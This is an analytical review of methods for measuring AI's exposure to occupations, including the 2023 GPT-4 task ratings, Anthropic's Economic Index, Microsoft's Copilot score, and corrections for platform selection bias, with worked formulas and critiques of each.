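Some movement from E2 to E1 should reflect changes in AI tools since 2023. The 2023 rubric listed summarising documents of more than 2,000 words and retrieving current facts from the internet as examples of work that needed extra software. The 2026 rubric assumes web browsing. A task that received half credit in 2023 because a chatbot could not look things up may deserve full credit now, but the 2023 file still gives it half.

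Updating the labels would still not settle what weight to use. Somebody estimating how much time AI could save this year has good reason to give no weight to software that does not exist, while somebody planning a four-year training course might give it full weight. Mouchel and colleagues kept the half weight for comparability, and they ask anyone who uses an index in policy to state the choice and give the results under the alternatives.

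### Judging the output instead of the task

All these ratings are opinions about how a model would perform if somebody tried it. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had models do the work and asked people with experience of the job to judge it. The researchers wanted to know whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks (a wave) or gradually on most tasks at once (a tide).

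The researchers first used GPT-4 to pick out O*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks they collected up to two written examples each, 12,078 in all, and kept only examples that experienced workers considered realistic. Five models, drawn from a set of 41, then attempted each example. The workers scored every answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would probably judge it. A score of 1 to 3 meant the answer needed substantial or complete rework, 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing, and 7 or more meant it was usable as delivered. They collected more than 60,000 scores.

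Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The fitted curve puts success at about 70% for a five-minute task and 54% for a 24-hour task, a smaller drop than one might expect. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, success would reach 88 to 97% by 2030, which the paper presents as an upper bound.

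The trial gives reason to doubt that a high exposure score means AI does the work well. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, although in 2023 GPT-4 had labelled every task of a legal secretary as exposed to a model or to software built on one. Both results can be right, because a draft letter that needs correcting may still halve the time the task takes. But an employer who wants to do without the secretary needs letters that nobody has to correct, and the 2023 labels don't measure whether AI can write them.

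Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, 69%, even though most of that work is manual. The trial left out purely physical tasks, so the figure covers the written part of the job and doesn't measure how much of a mechanic's week AI could take over. Exposure scores are at least an attempt to estimate that share, because they count the physical tasks as zeros.

The trial also depends on a rating, since GPT-4 decided which tasks were worth testing, and the trial could not detect any it wrongly ruled out. Each model also received a self-contained written example, whereas an office worker often has to find the right file or ask a colleague what the client really wants. Lund and colleagues report that AI agents acceptably completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses whole projects from real remote work, when it came out in 2025. Both tests covered systems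 available by 2025, so neither is a fair measure of today's. The gap between 60% and 2.5% still suggests that results depend heavily on what a researcher gives the model.

Actual use provides another check on the ratings. Anthropic found that 97% of the tasks observed in four reports on Claude use had a 2023 score of 0.5 or 1. Only about half of all O*NET tasks have such a score, so the ratings are much better than chance at identifying work people use AI for. They are less good at indicating how many people do so. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use, but far from all of it. In most occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers use it.

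### How the 2023 scores travel

The scores are popular for good reasons. GPT-4 could label all of O*NET for very little money, so every occupation could be scored. The scores also came out in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT, when hardly anybody had data on AI at work. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls such scores conjecture rather than measurement, but defends them as a stopgap that can help governments decide where to direct support. That defence depends on the lack of detailed data about how workers use AI. It is weaker than it was in 2023, because surveys like the one by Bick and colleagues have begun to supply that data.

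Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them, and they do not predict when people will adopt it. They note that their human raters knew language models well but came from too narrow a range of occupations to know most of the jobs they were judging. They also doubt whether anyone can fully break an occupation into tasks, since a list may omit skills that people use without naming them. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task list is not a valid picture of how people work.

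People who reuse the scores often leave out these warnings. Lund and colleagues traced a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 by universities, research groups, AI companies and governments that rely on the 2023 scores. One of them, by Heck and others, cites only two later studies that had used the scores, so a reader must follow the references back to learn that the ratings are from 2023. Over the same three years, the best models' results on a broad index of AI abilities rose by about 26%. Lund and colleagues object most to using the scores to answer a different question. The original study estimated what a language model could speed up, but policymakers now use its scores to decide which workers need protection and which regions are at risk.

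According to Northwestern University, Yin noticed how unstable the scores were while helping job agencies in Maine and Virginia design services, especially for workers with disabilities. An agency with a fixed budget might retrain accountants if it used Claude's ratings but not if it used Gemini's.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares AI exposure with working conditions, reuses the 2023 β scores carefully, stating that they do not record workers completing tasks with AI. But like Mouchel and colleagues, it uses GPT-4's ratings and omits the human ones, which "GPTs are GPTs" presented as its main results. With exposure through software counted in full, the human raters marked 15 occupations as completely exposed and GPT-4 marked 86.

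## The Anthropic Economic Index: sorting chatbot conversations into job tasks

The 2023 ratings estimate which tasks a language model could speed up. Anthropic's Economic Index, launched in early 2025, counts the tasks for which people already seem to be using one. The company uses Claude to match each conversation in a sample of Claude conversations to an O*NET task, and its researchers add up the matches by occupation. Economists outside the company have used the published results to study changes in the labour market.

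### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The main sample was one million conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, the chatbot's website, from 16 to 23 December 2024. It excluded companies with business subscriptions and companies whose software sends requests to Claude through its API.

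The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that has Claude answer set questions about each conversation and gives researchers only the totals, so they did not read these conversations themselves. Claude first answers whether a conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task, and Clio drops it if the answer is no.

Claude then picks one O*NET task out of nearly 20,000, which is too many to show it at once. To narrow the choice, the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree. Software converted the wording of each task into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then grouped tasks with similar numbers, about 40 to a group. Claude wrote broader headings for the groups. Repeating the process produced 12 broad headings, 474 narrower ones, and 19,530 tasks. For each conversation, Claude chooses a broad heading, then a narrower one, then a task, so if it chooses the wrong heading, it can't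 get to the right task. If several tasks fit, it chooses the most relevant one. The researchers report similar results when they allowed up to three.

Next, Clio removes every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. This protects users' privacy and reduces noise, but the Index then treats a task with only a dozen conversations in the sample as unused.

The last step is to assign the conversations to occupations. When O*NET lists a task under several occupations, the researchers divide that task's conversations equally among them. If 1,200 conversations match a task that four occupations share, each occupation gets 300, whether it has a million workers or five thousand.

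In the first edition, 37.2% of conversations matched computer and mathematical occupations, and 10.3% matched arts, design and media. Conversations matched at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but three-quarters or more in only 4%. They matched a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, because they covered research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

An advantage of this method is that it records what people did, so it doesn't depend on raters' guesses about AI or workers' memories of how often they use it. A sample of a million conversations is also far larger than any survey of workers. Anthropic can draw a new sample within months, and it publishes the task totals. Clio can also find work that O*NET lacks, because it can group conversations by topic without a preset list. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found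 in this way that about 5% of API traffic concerned developing and testing AI systems.

### How reliable the matching is

To check the matching, Handa and colleagues read 150 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, which its privacy policy allows staff to read. They judged the broad heading acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the narrower heading in 91.3% and the task in 86%. With only 150 conversations, the 86% figure could be off by about six points either way, and people who send feedback may not be typical users. "Acceptable" is also a lenient standard because O*NET contains many similar tasks.

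In a second, more demanding check, the researchers grouped similar requests from about 2.8 million conversations and matched each group, rather than each conversation, to a task. If the matching were reliable at every level, the two methods would give similar results. The correlation between them was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The second method also skipped the question about occupational relevance, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers mostly attribute the gap to O*NET, which lists near-identical tasks separately, including two about finding the cause of a computer fault.

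The finding that computing dominates Claude use is therefore solid. Figures for individual tasks are much less reliable, and Anthropic's measure of observed exposure starts from them.

Claude's conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise on them. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, built a similar index from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations by people given free access. A model summarises each request, software finds the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning, and another model discards any that do not involve the same core skill as the request. About 15% of the 789,768 conversations that seemed relevant to an occupation had no task left after this step.

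Both indices show heavy chatbot use for programming and the arts, and less use for legal work than for any other white-collar field. But the arts rank first in the open index, while computing ranks first in Anthropic's. In the open index, only 0.4% of occupations show use for three-quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. The open index had fewer conversations and a different cut-off, so this gap is hard to interpret. It also shows surprisingly heavy use in protective services, the category for police officers and security guards, because translation was misclassified there.

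### What the "automation" and "augmentation" labels describe

Clio also uses Claude to pick which of five patterns best describes the user's side of a conversation. Handa and colleagues classify two of the patterns as automation and three as augmentation.

| Pattern | Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task | Has Claude format a document |
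| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports back what happened, such as an error message | Gets a faulty script to run |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Asks for changes over several rounds | Develops a marketing plan |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has Claude check the user's own work | Asks whether a database query is correct |

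Claude can also label a conversation as fitting no pattern. In another check of 150 conversations, the researchers agreed with Claude's label 90.7% of the time. In the first edition, 57% of conversations counted as augmentation and 43% as automation.

The boundary between the labels is not always clear, and a request to revise a draft can fall on either side. In the 2025 paper, a user who asks for concrete figures in a draft marketing plan is iterating, which counts as augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to "make it more casual".

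Even a perfect label would describe only how the conversation went. A worker whose conversations are labelled automation may keep the same job and hours. If a shop owner spends half an hour improving a leaflet with Claude instead of paying a copywriter, the conversation is labelled augmentation, although a copywriter has lost paid work. Often no worker is involved. Many of the directive conversations in the 2025 sample were about schoolwork, such as geometry problems.

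The logs also don't record what users do with the answer. Handa and his colleagues point out that users may rewrite it after copying it out of the chat window, in which case some conversations counted as automation produced only a first draft.

### Which changes between editions are real

In the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues reported that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. They also examined API traffic, which the first edition had left out, and labelled 77% of it automation and 12% augmentation. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation on Claude.ai was ahead again, at 52%.

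| Date of conversations | Model that assigned the labels | Automation on Claude.ai | Automation in API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | An earlier Claude model | 41% | Not sampled |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | About 75% |

The table gives 41% for December 2024, but the original paper gave 43%, probably because the totals in later editions include conversations that fit no pattern.

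Each edition in the table used a different model to assign the labels. To test the effect, Appel and colleagues relabelled the August 2025 conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous edition's model, and got 45% instead of 49%. So about half of the eight-point rise since December 2024 came from changing the model. The rest may be real, since the shift appeared across many kinds of occupation, but the December labels came from a still older model, which may also have affected the figure. The four-point fall by November 2025 coincided with another change of model. Anthropic describes the effects of such changes as modest, but in the August test changing the model made a difference as large as the fall. Without a similar test on the November data, nobody can tell whether people had started using Claude differently.

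Changes to the product affect the figures too. Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, and the share of conversations matched to a task about searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% by August. People were using Claude for more searching, but this is not evidence that librarians' or researchers' work had changed.

The 77% automation share for API traffic needs particular care. The sample was a million records from customers who together account for about half of the traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. Each record is a single request and reply, with no link to earlier ones. An exchange from the middle of a long collaboration can therefore look like a complete handover, which probably raises the automation share. Software probably also hands over whole tasks more often than people do, since the output can go straight into another system. But customers also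 build Claude into their own products, so a "business" request may come from a member of the public using a customer's app.

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the automation share of API traffic had fallen steeply by February 2026. Anthropic also reported that Claude Code, its programming agent, had come to make up a large part of that traffic, and that it breaks work into small requests, which the Index labels as separate tasks. The fall may therefore reflect what the sample contains more than any change in how businesses use AI.

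The Index's figures for how many tasks AI has reached have a different problem. The share of occupations in which people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36% in the first edition to 49% in January 2026, and barely changed in March. The 49% counts every task that has appeared in any edition, so it can only go up, even if people stop using Claude for some of those tasks.

### Measures of success and complexity

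In a tally of conversations, a five-minute fix to a program counts the same as an overhaul if both match the same debugging task. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic therefore had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need for each piece of work, how much schooling a reader would need to understand the request, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether it succeeded.

On Claude.ai, the average piece of work would have taken a professional 3.1 hours working alone, but took about 15 minutes with Claude. Claude classified 67% of the conversations as successful, compared with 49% of API records. In the API data, the success rate fell from about 60% for work of under an hour to 45% for work of five hours or more.

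The success rates are based on Claude's own judgments of its work. Anthropic compared these judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and kept the questions on which Claude's answers pointed in the right direction, without expecting them to be exact. The rates also depend on what people choose to ask. If users avoid requests that they expect to fail, the rates will overstate what Claude can do with a typical task. If they respond to a better model with harder requests, the rates may not rise at all.

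Somerstep and his colleagues avoided this selection by testing an AI agent on almost 5,000 workplace requests generated from O*NET tasks in nine occupations. The agent, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, usually followed the right general plan but made only about 60% of the required calls to other software correctly. The same model also wrote the requests, simulated the software and, in some tests, simulated the user, so the result may not carry over to a real office.

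Anthropic also used its time estimates to calculate how much AI might add to American productivity growth over a decade. It got 1.8 percentage points a year, or 1.0 to 1.2 after discounting each time saving by the success rate. Both estimates include only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. Anthropic chose that cutoff because it reproduced an earlier result from a smaller sample. With a cutoff of 15, the 1.8-point estimate would have been about 5 points. The choice of cutoff can therefore change the estimate more than adjusting for the AI's success rate does.

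### The June 2026 edition and its survey

Each earlier edition used a single week of data, which is risky because people use chatbots differently at different times. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and could track use by the hour. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on 16 April, which is good evidence that chatbot use in the logs closely reflects real events.

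The edition also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, most often explanations (17%) and documents or reports (15%). The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, but a single prompt in Claude Code. If people move from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, the automation share may rise even though they are writing the same posts.

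Because the logs do not show how people's jobs are going, Anthropic also surveyed its users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of their conversations. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of that group gave AI as the reason. More than a third of respondents put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

People with the highest share of conversations labelled as automation were more optimistic than others about pay, job security and finding a new job. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may be more willing to hand over work, and workers can be wrong about the future. Still, the finding is a reason not to read a high automation share as a warning of job losses.

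Anthropic's public dashboard for the Index still gave 26 June 2026 as the date of its last update in mid-November.

### Who is asking?

Suppose a student asks Claude to calculate an equilibrium constant, a measure of how far a chemical reaction goes before it settles. Chemists do such calculations, so the conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task and passes the first step. In the next step, Claude identifies the task it performed, regardless of who asked for it, and may well choose one of a chemist's tasks. The Index would then show more use of AI in chemistry, though the student was doing homework.

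Handa and colleagues recognise the problem, mentioning people who ask for an omelette recipe or advice on their own diet. They estimate that 23% of the conversations that passed the first step were not for work, but were reassured that most of these still resembled occupational tasks, such as planning a holiday as a travel agent would. This resemblance helps if the aim is to learn what AI can do, but counting these conversations gives a false picture of how many travel agents use it. Holidaymakers who plan their own trips with Claude may also reduce the demand for travel agents, and the Index cannot separate this effect from travel agents working faster.

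Many chatbot conversations are not about work. Anthropic classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. Most messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT are not about work either. In WildChat, Somerstep and colleagues found that 52.7% of conversations had no occupational relevance, which they describe as very close to the June 2024 figure in a study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), published by OpenAI. The OpenAI study matched messages to O*NET's broader work activities rather than to single tasks. The most common included "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", which nearly every job involves. Matching at this level avoids implying that the user has a particular occupation, such as chemist, but it also makes it harder to tell which occupations are affected.

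Even when people use Claude for work, the task may not belong to their own job. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other tasks, such as writing or programming, and the Index counts these as the work of writers and programmers. If a manager now uses Claude to do something a programmer used to do, the programmer may be losing work, but the figures would look the same if programmers were using Claude themselves.

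The Index also matched all Claude.ai use in August 2025 to American job descriptions, although only 21.6% of that use came from the United States. Anthropic found that a notable part of the activity in Utah, which had one of the highest rates of use per person, was possibly coordinated abuse rather than ordinary use. It later left Wyoming and the Seychelles out of its geographical comparisons for similar reasons.

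### Agents inside company systems

Companies increasingly run AI as agents, which carry out a series of steps using other software and need fewer instructions along the way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that its employees worked. This does not show that the agents had replaced six employees for each one who remained. The company was producing more code per person, and even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything that their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A log of the agents' requests would record the code but not the time that people spent checking it. Nor would it show that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

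Chat logs do not reliably show delegation either. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) point out that a prompt takes little effort, so the same entry could come from a casual experiment or from somebody who relies on AI every day. They looked instead at skill files, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. Many developers publish theirs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The researchers began with 3.8 million files collected in July 2026 and could retrieve the contents of about half. They removed files that were too short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicates, which left about 888,000. They then used software to measure how similar in meaning each file's description was to each O*NET task, and combined the results into scores for 748 occupations, giving more weight to important tasks.

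The scores agreed more closely with estimates of what AI can do than with records of chatbot use. Better-paid occupations had higher scores among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but lower scores among those that require a master's degree or more. The researchers suggest that the work in these advanced-degree jobs may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may have more freedom to decide when to hand it over to AI. They found the same patterns in a separate collection of skills from a marketplace run by the AI company Manus.

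A skill file is better evidence of delegation than a single chat, because somebody wrote down how an agent should do the work. But it does not show whether anyone uses the agent, or how often. Because duplicates are removed, a file copied by a thousand people counts once. The people who write these files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and a programmer can publish instructions for reviewing contracts without any lawyer using them. The data also leave out instructions that companies keep private, which may include the ones that matter most for their staff.

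Anthropic has had to use interviews to learn how such systems affect jobs, since a company's requests to Claude may not show that it decided against filling a post. In November 2026 it published interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The publication is called *Working with AI*, the same title as the 2025 study that matched chatbot conversations to O*NET's intermediate activities. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

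## Observed exposure, and what happens when the platform is changed

The Economic Index counts the tasks that people bring to Claude. In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory turned those counts into a score for each occupation. Their paper, *Labor market impacts of AI*, calls the score "observed exposure" and presents it as a measure of displacement risk. They hope it will identify vulnerable jobs before any losses show up in official statistics. Because the score relies on one company's logs, it can only do this if a score built from another company's logs would identify roughly the same jobs.

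### How a task comes to count

The score combines O*NET's task lists, the 2023 exposure ratings, and Claude logs from August and November 2025. Mouchel and colleagues set out the rule for a single task as a product of three terms:

r = A × B × w

- A is 1 if the logs contain at least 100 work uses of the task, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if the task's 2023 rating is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- w runs from 0.5 to 1 and rises with the share of uses that count as automation.

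A work use is either a work-related conversation on Claude.ai or a request through the API. The minimum of 100 is about 0.0025% of the traffic. "Automation" is the Index's label for a style of use. Fully automated use has a weight of 1 and augmentative use a weight of 0.5. The occupation's score is the average of r across its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long workers spend on each.

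Take again the legal secretary who spends 40% of the time drafting letters, 40% updating case files and 20% receiving clients. Suppose that the logs contain 5,000 work uses for drafting letters, 60% of them automated. If w is a simple average of the two weights, it is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Suppose that updating case files has 90 uses, which is too few to count. Receiving clients had a rating of 0 in 2023, so it does not count either. The secretary's observed exposure is

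(0.4 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.32

This is about half the theoretical score of 0.6. But if the logs contained ten more uses for case files, and all 100 were automated, observed exposure would rise to 0.72. That would exceed the theoretical score because the 2023 rating determines only whether a task counts, not how much. Once a task has 100 uses, further use adds nothing, so a task with 100,000 uses can score the same as one with 100.

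Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgement calls at every step, such as how much use is enough and how much more weight to give automation than augmentation. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This is reassuring about the formula, but every version used Claude's logs, so they could not test whether the ranking depends on who uses Claude.

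Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a score above zero. A zero may mean that people do not use AI for the task or have been slow to start. It may also mean that the task is too rare to reach 100 uses, or that people use a different product for it, as lawyers do with specialist legal services.

### High exposure without a clear rise in unemployment

Claude covered 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94% in the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory take the gap as a sign that AI is far from reaching its potential, but part of it comes from the scoring. Augmentative use, in which a person works through a task with the chatbot, has half weight, so if programmers used Claude only in this way, coverage could not exceed 50% even if they used it for every feasible task. Tasks for which they used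 ChatGPT would not count.

Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, with 75% coverage, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were also near the top, at 67%. 30% of workers were in occupations with zero coverage, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those with zero coverage, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the zero-coverage group. These figures describe the workforce of late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

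To check the score, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of additional coverage, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory regard the link with coverage as some validation but call it slight. They also note that past official forecasts of occupational growth added little beyond what existing trends already showed. The comparison is with a forecast rather than actual job losses, and the forecasters may already have taken AI into account.

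They looked for actual harm in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, which asks unemployed people about their last job. They compared unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with zero coverage. The gap had hardly changed since late 2022, and the small increase they estimated was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no clear effect when they moved the cut-off for "most exposed" or used unemployment insurance claims instead.

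This result is good evidence against a large shock. If unemployment in the exposed group had doubled from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled in the 2007–2009 recession, the comparison would have shown it. But Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. They could easily have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5%, which would mean a sixth more unemployed people in the group.

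There is weak evidence that hiring slowed among people aged 22 to 25. Each month, about 2% of this age group started a job in an occupation with zero coverage, and that rate held steady. The rate at which they started jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. The young people who weren't hired into these occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to college. Surveys also often record job changes inaccurately.

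### Microsoft's measure, and the list of doomed jobs

In the 2025 study *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers built a score from the logs of a different product, the free chatbot Bing Copilot. They used 100,000 American conversations from January to September 2024 and another 100,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

The researchers matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities twice, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. If a shopkeeper asks why the till won't print receipts, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to give technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common. Conversations matched about three goals and six actions on average, whereas the Economic Index usually assigns one task. The matching is fairly rough. On a scale where 0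 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people agreed at 0.51 and the AI classifier agreed with people at 0.40.

For each occupation, the score adds up the following product over its activities:

importance × completion rate × scope

Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation, based on O*NET ratings. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which, according to an AI model, Copilot completed the user's task. Scope is the share in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. If writing has an importance of 0.3 in an occupation, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, it adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the occupation's score. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and another for AI actions, and average them.

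How high the scores are depends heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, which the researchers chose to minimise the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered. They therefore recommend using the scores to compare occupations, not as absolute figures.

Interpreters, writers, and sales and customer service representatives had some of the highest scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings, but only 0.13 with wages. Oddly, legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, scored 0.06, the same as agricultural workers. Language models are much better at reading contracts than at farm work, so the low score probably reflects how few people used a free chatbot for paralegals' activities.

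The press soon presented the ranking as a list of doomed jobs. Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) opened with "It's RIP for journalists", though the site later added comments from Kiran Tomlinson, who led the study. Tomlinson told Fortune that the research "does not indicate" that AI "can fully perform any single occupation". In Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, the researchers said they had drawn no conclusions about jobs disappearing and had warned readers against doing so. They also said their method was unlikely to yield firm conclusions about displacement, partly because it is nearly impossible to tell which conversations were for work.

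*Working with AI* calls it a mistake to assume that occupations with high AI-action scores will lose jobs while those with high user-goal scores will gain from AI, because the outcome depends on business decisions that are hard to predict. The score also doesn't include data on staffing, hours or hiring.

### Changing the logs and nothing else

Anthropic's and Microsoft's scores differ in both their formulas and their users, so comparing them cannot show how much the choice of platform matters. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of the platform by running the same regression with ten versions of the exposure score. The regression estimates whether employment changed more after 2022 in occupations with high exposure than in those with low exposure. It uses 13.1 million records of people aged 16 to 64 from the American Community Survey, a government household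 survey, for 2015 to 2024.

The table gives seven of the ten results. Each is the estimated change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another.

| Source of the exposure score | Estimated change in employment |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations, December 2024 | −0.12 |
| Claude.ai conversations, August 2025 | −0.16 |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | −0.22 |
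| Massenkoff and McCrory's measure | −0.14 |
| The same measure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Microsoft's Copilot score | −0.19 |
| The same score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.11 |

The estimated effect is 1.9 times as large with the latest release of Claude.ai logs as with the earliest. Both estimates use employment records that end in 2024, so nothing that happened to workers between the two releases can explain the difference. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some scores lack values for some occupations and the number of records ranges from 8.6 to 12.3 million.

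Yin and Ogut attribute the movement mainly to changes in who used Claude and for what. Between February and August 2025, when programmers were taking up Claude Code, the estimate moved by 0.031. Between November 2025 and February 2026, when there was no major product launch, it moved by only 0.008. This fits their explanation, but in both periods Anthropic also changed the model that sorted the conversations, and Yin and Ogut accept that the models may have contributed.

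Yin and Ogut also rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure separately from Claude.ai logs and from API logs, which they treat as the consumer and enterprise channels. In each of three releases, the consumer version showed a fall in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 points, while the enterprise version showed a rise of 0.02 to 0.06 points. They argue that only the users can explain the difference in sign, because the company, the models and the classifier are the same.

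That conclusion is too strong. The evidence for a rise is weak, since none of the enterprise estimates differs significantly from zero. When Yin and Ogut used the raw shares of API traffic as the exposure score, the estimates were clearly negative, at −0.14 and −0.15, much like the consumer ones. The channels also differ in more than their users, because the API records hold only single exchanges and the classifier may sort the same work differently there. The safer conclusion is that one set of logs can yield a small but significant fall in employment where another yields no detectable effect.

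### The selection ratio

Platform selection is the distortion that arises because one AI product's users are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut measure it by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment. For computer and mathematical occupations on Claude.ai in February 2026, the ratio is

32.3% ÷ 3.4% = 9.5

and for food preparation and serving it is

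0.7% ÷ 8.8% = 0.08

A ratio of 1 would mean that the work is as common in the logs as in the economy. Computing work's share of the logs is more than nine times its share of jobs, while food preparation's is less than a tenth. The ratios also differ between two channels of the same company.

| Occupational group | Share of US employment | Ratio on Claude.ai | Ratio in API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
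| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Teaching looks heavily exposed on Claude.ai and lightly exposed in the API traffic, while office work shows the opposite pattern.

Yin and Ogut then correct for selection by dividing each occupation's exposure score by its ratio. With Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, this cuts the estimated fall in employment by 93%, from 0.139 to 0.010 points. With Microsoft's score, it cuts the estimate by 42%, and the result remains significant. They expected this smaller cut because Copilot's mix of occupations is closer to the workforce. The correction also weakens the link between Anthropic's measure and official job projections. One standard deviation more exposure goes with projected growth 0.38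 points lower over the decade, instead of 0.70.

The correction also changes which occupations rank highest. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed before the correction, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers are at the top after it. In a hypothetical example from Yin and Ogut, a $10 billion retraining fund that followed the uncorrected ranking would give 39% of its money to occupations that the corrected ranking does not identify as exposed.

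But the corrected ranking is not necessarily right, because the ratio captures more than selection. Programmers may be common in the logs because Claude is especially good at programming. If so, part of the 9.5 is real exposure, and dividing by it removes what the score was meant to measure. Yin and Ogut found that the ratio tends to be higher where workers say they use AI more, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. They treat this as support for their account of selection, but one would also expect it if the logs reflected real differences in how useful AI is.

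Dividing by the ratio also gives larger occupations higher scores, even though having millions of cashiers does not make a cashier's work more exposed. If the score is an occupation's share of conversations, dividing it by the ratio gives the occupation's share of employment, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge (32.3% ÷ 9.5 = 3.4%).

Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's measure as weighting the 2023 ratings by each occupation's share of conversations. Under the rule that Mouchel and colleagues set out, however, a task only has to reach 100 conversations, and any beyond that add nothing to its score. Selection still matters, because tasks common among Claude's users are likelier to reach 100. But nine times as many conversations do not produce a score nine times as high, so dividing by nine probably corrects too much, and the 93% cut is likely to overstate how much of the original estimate came from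 selection.

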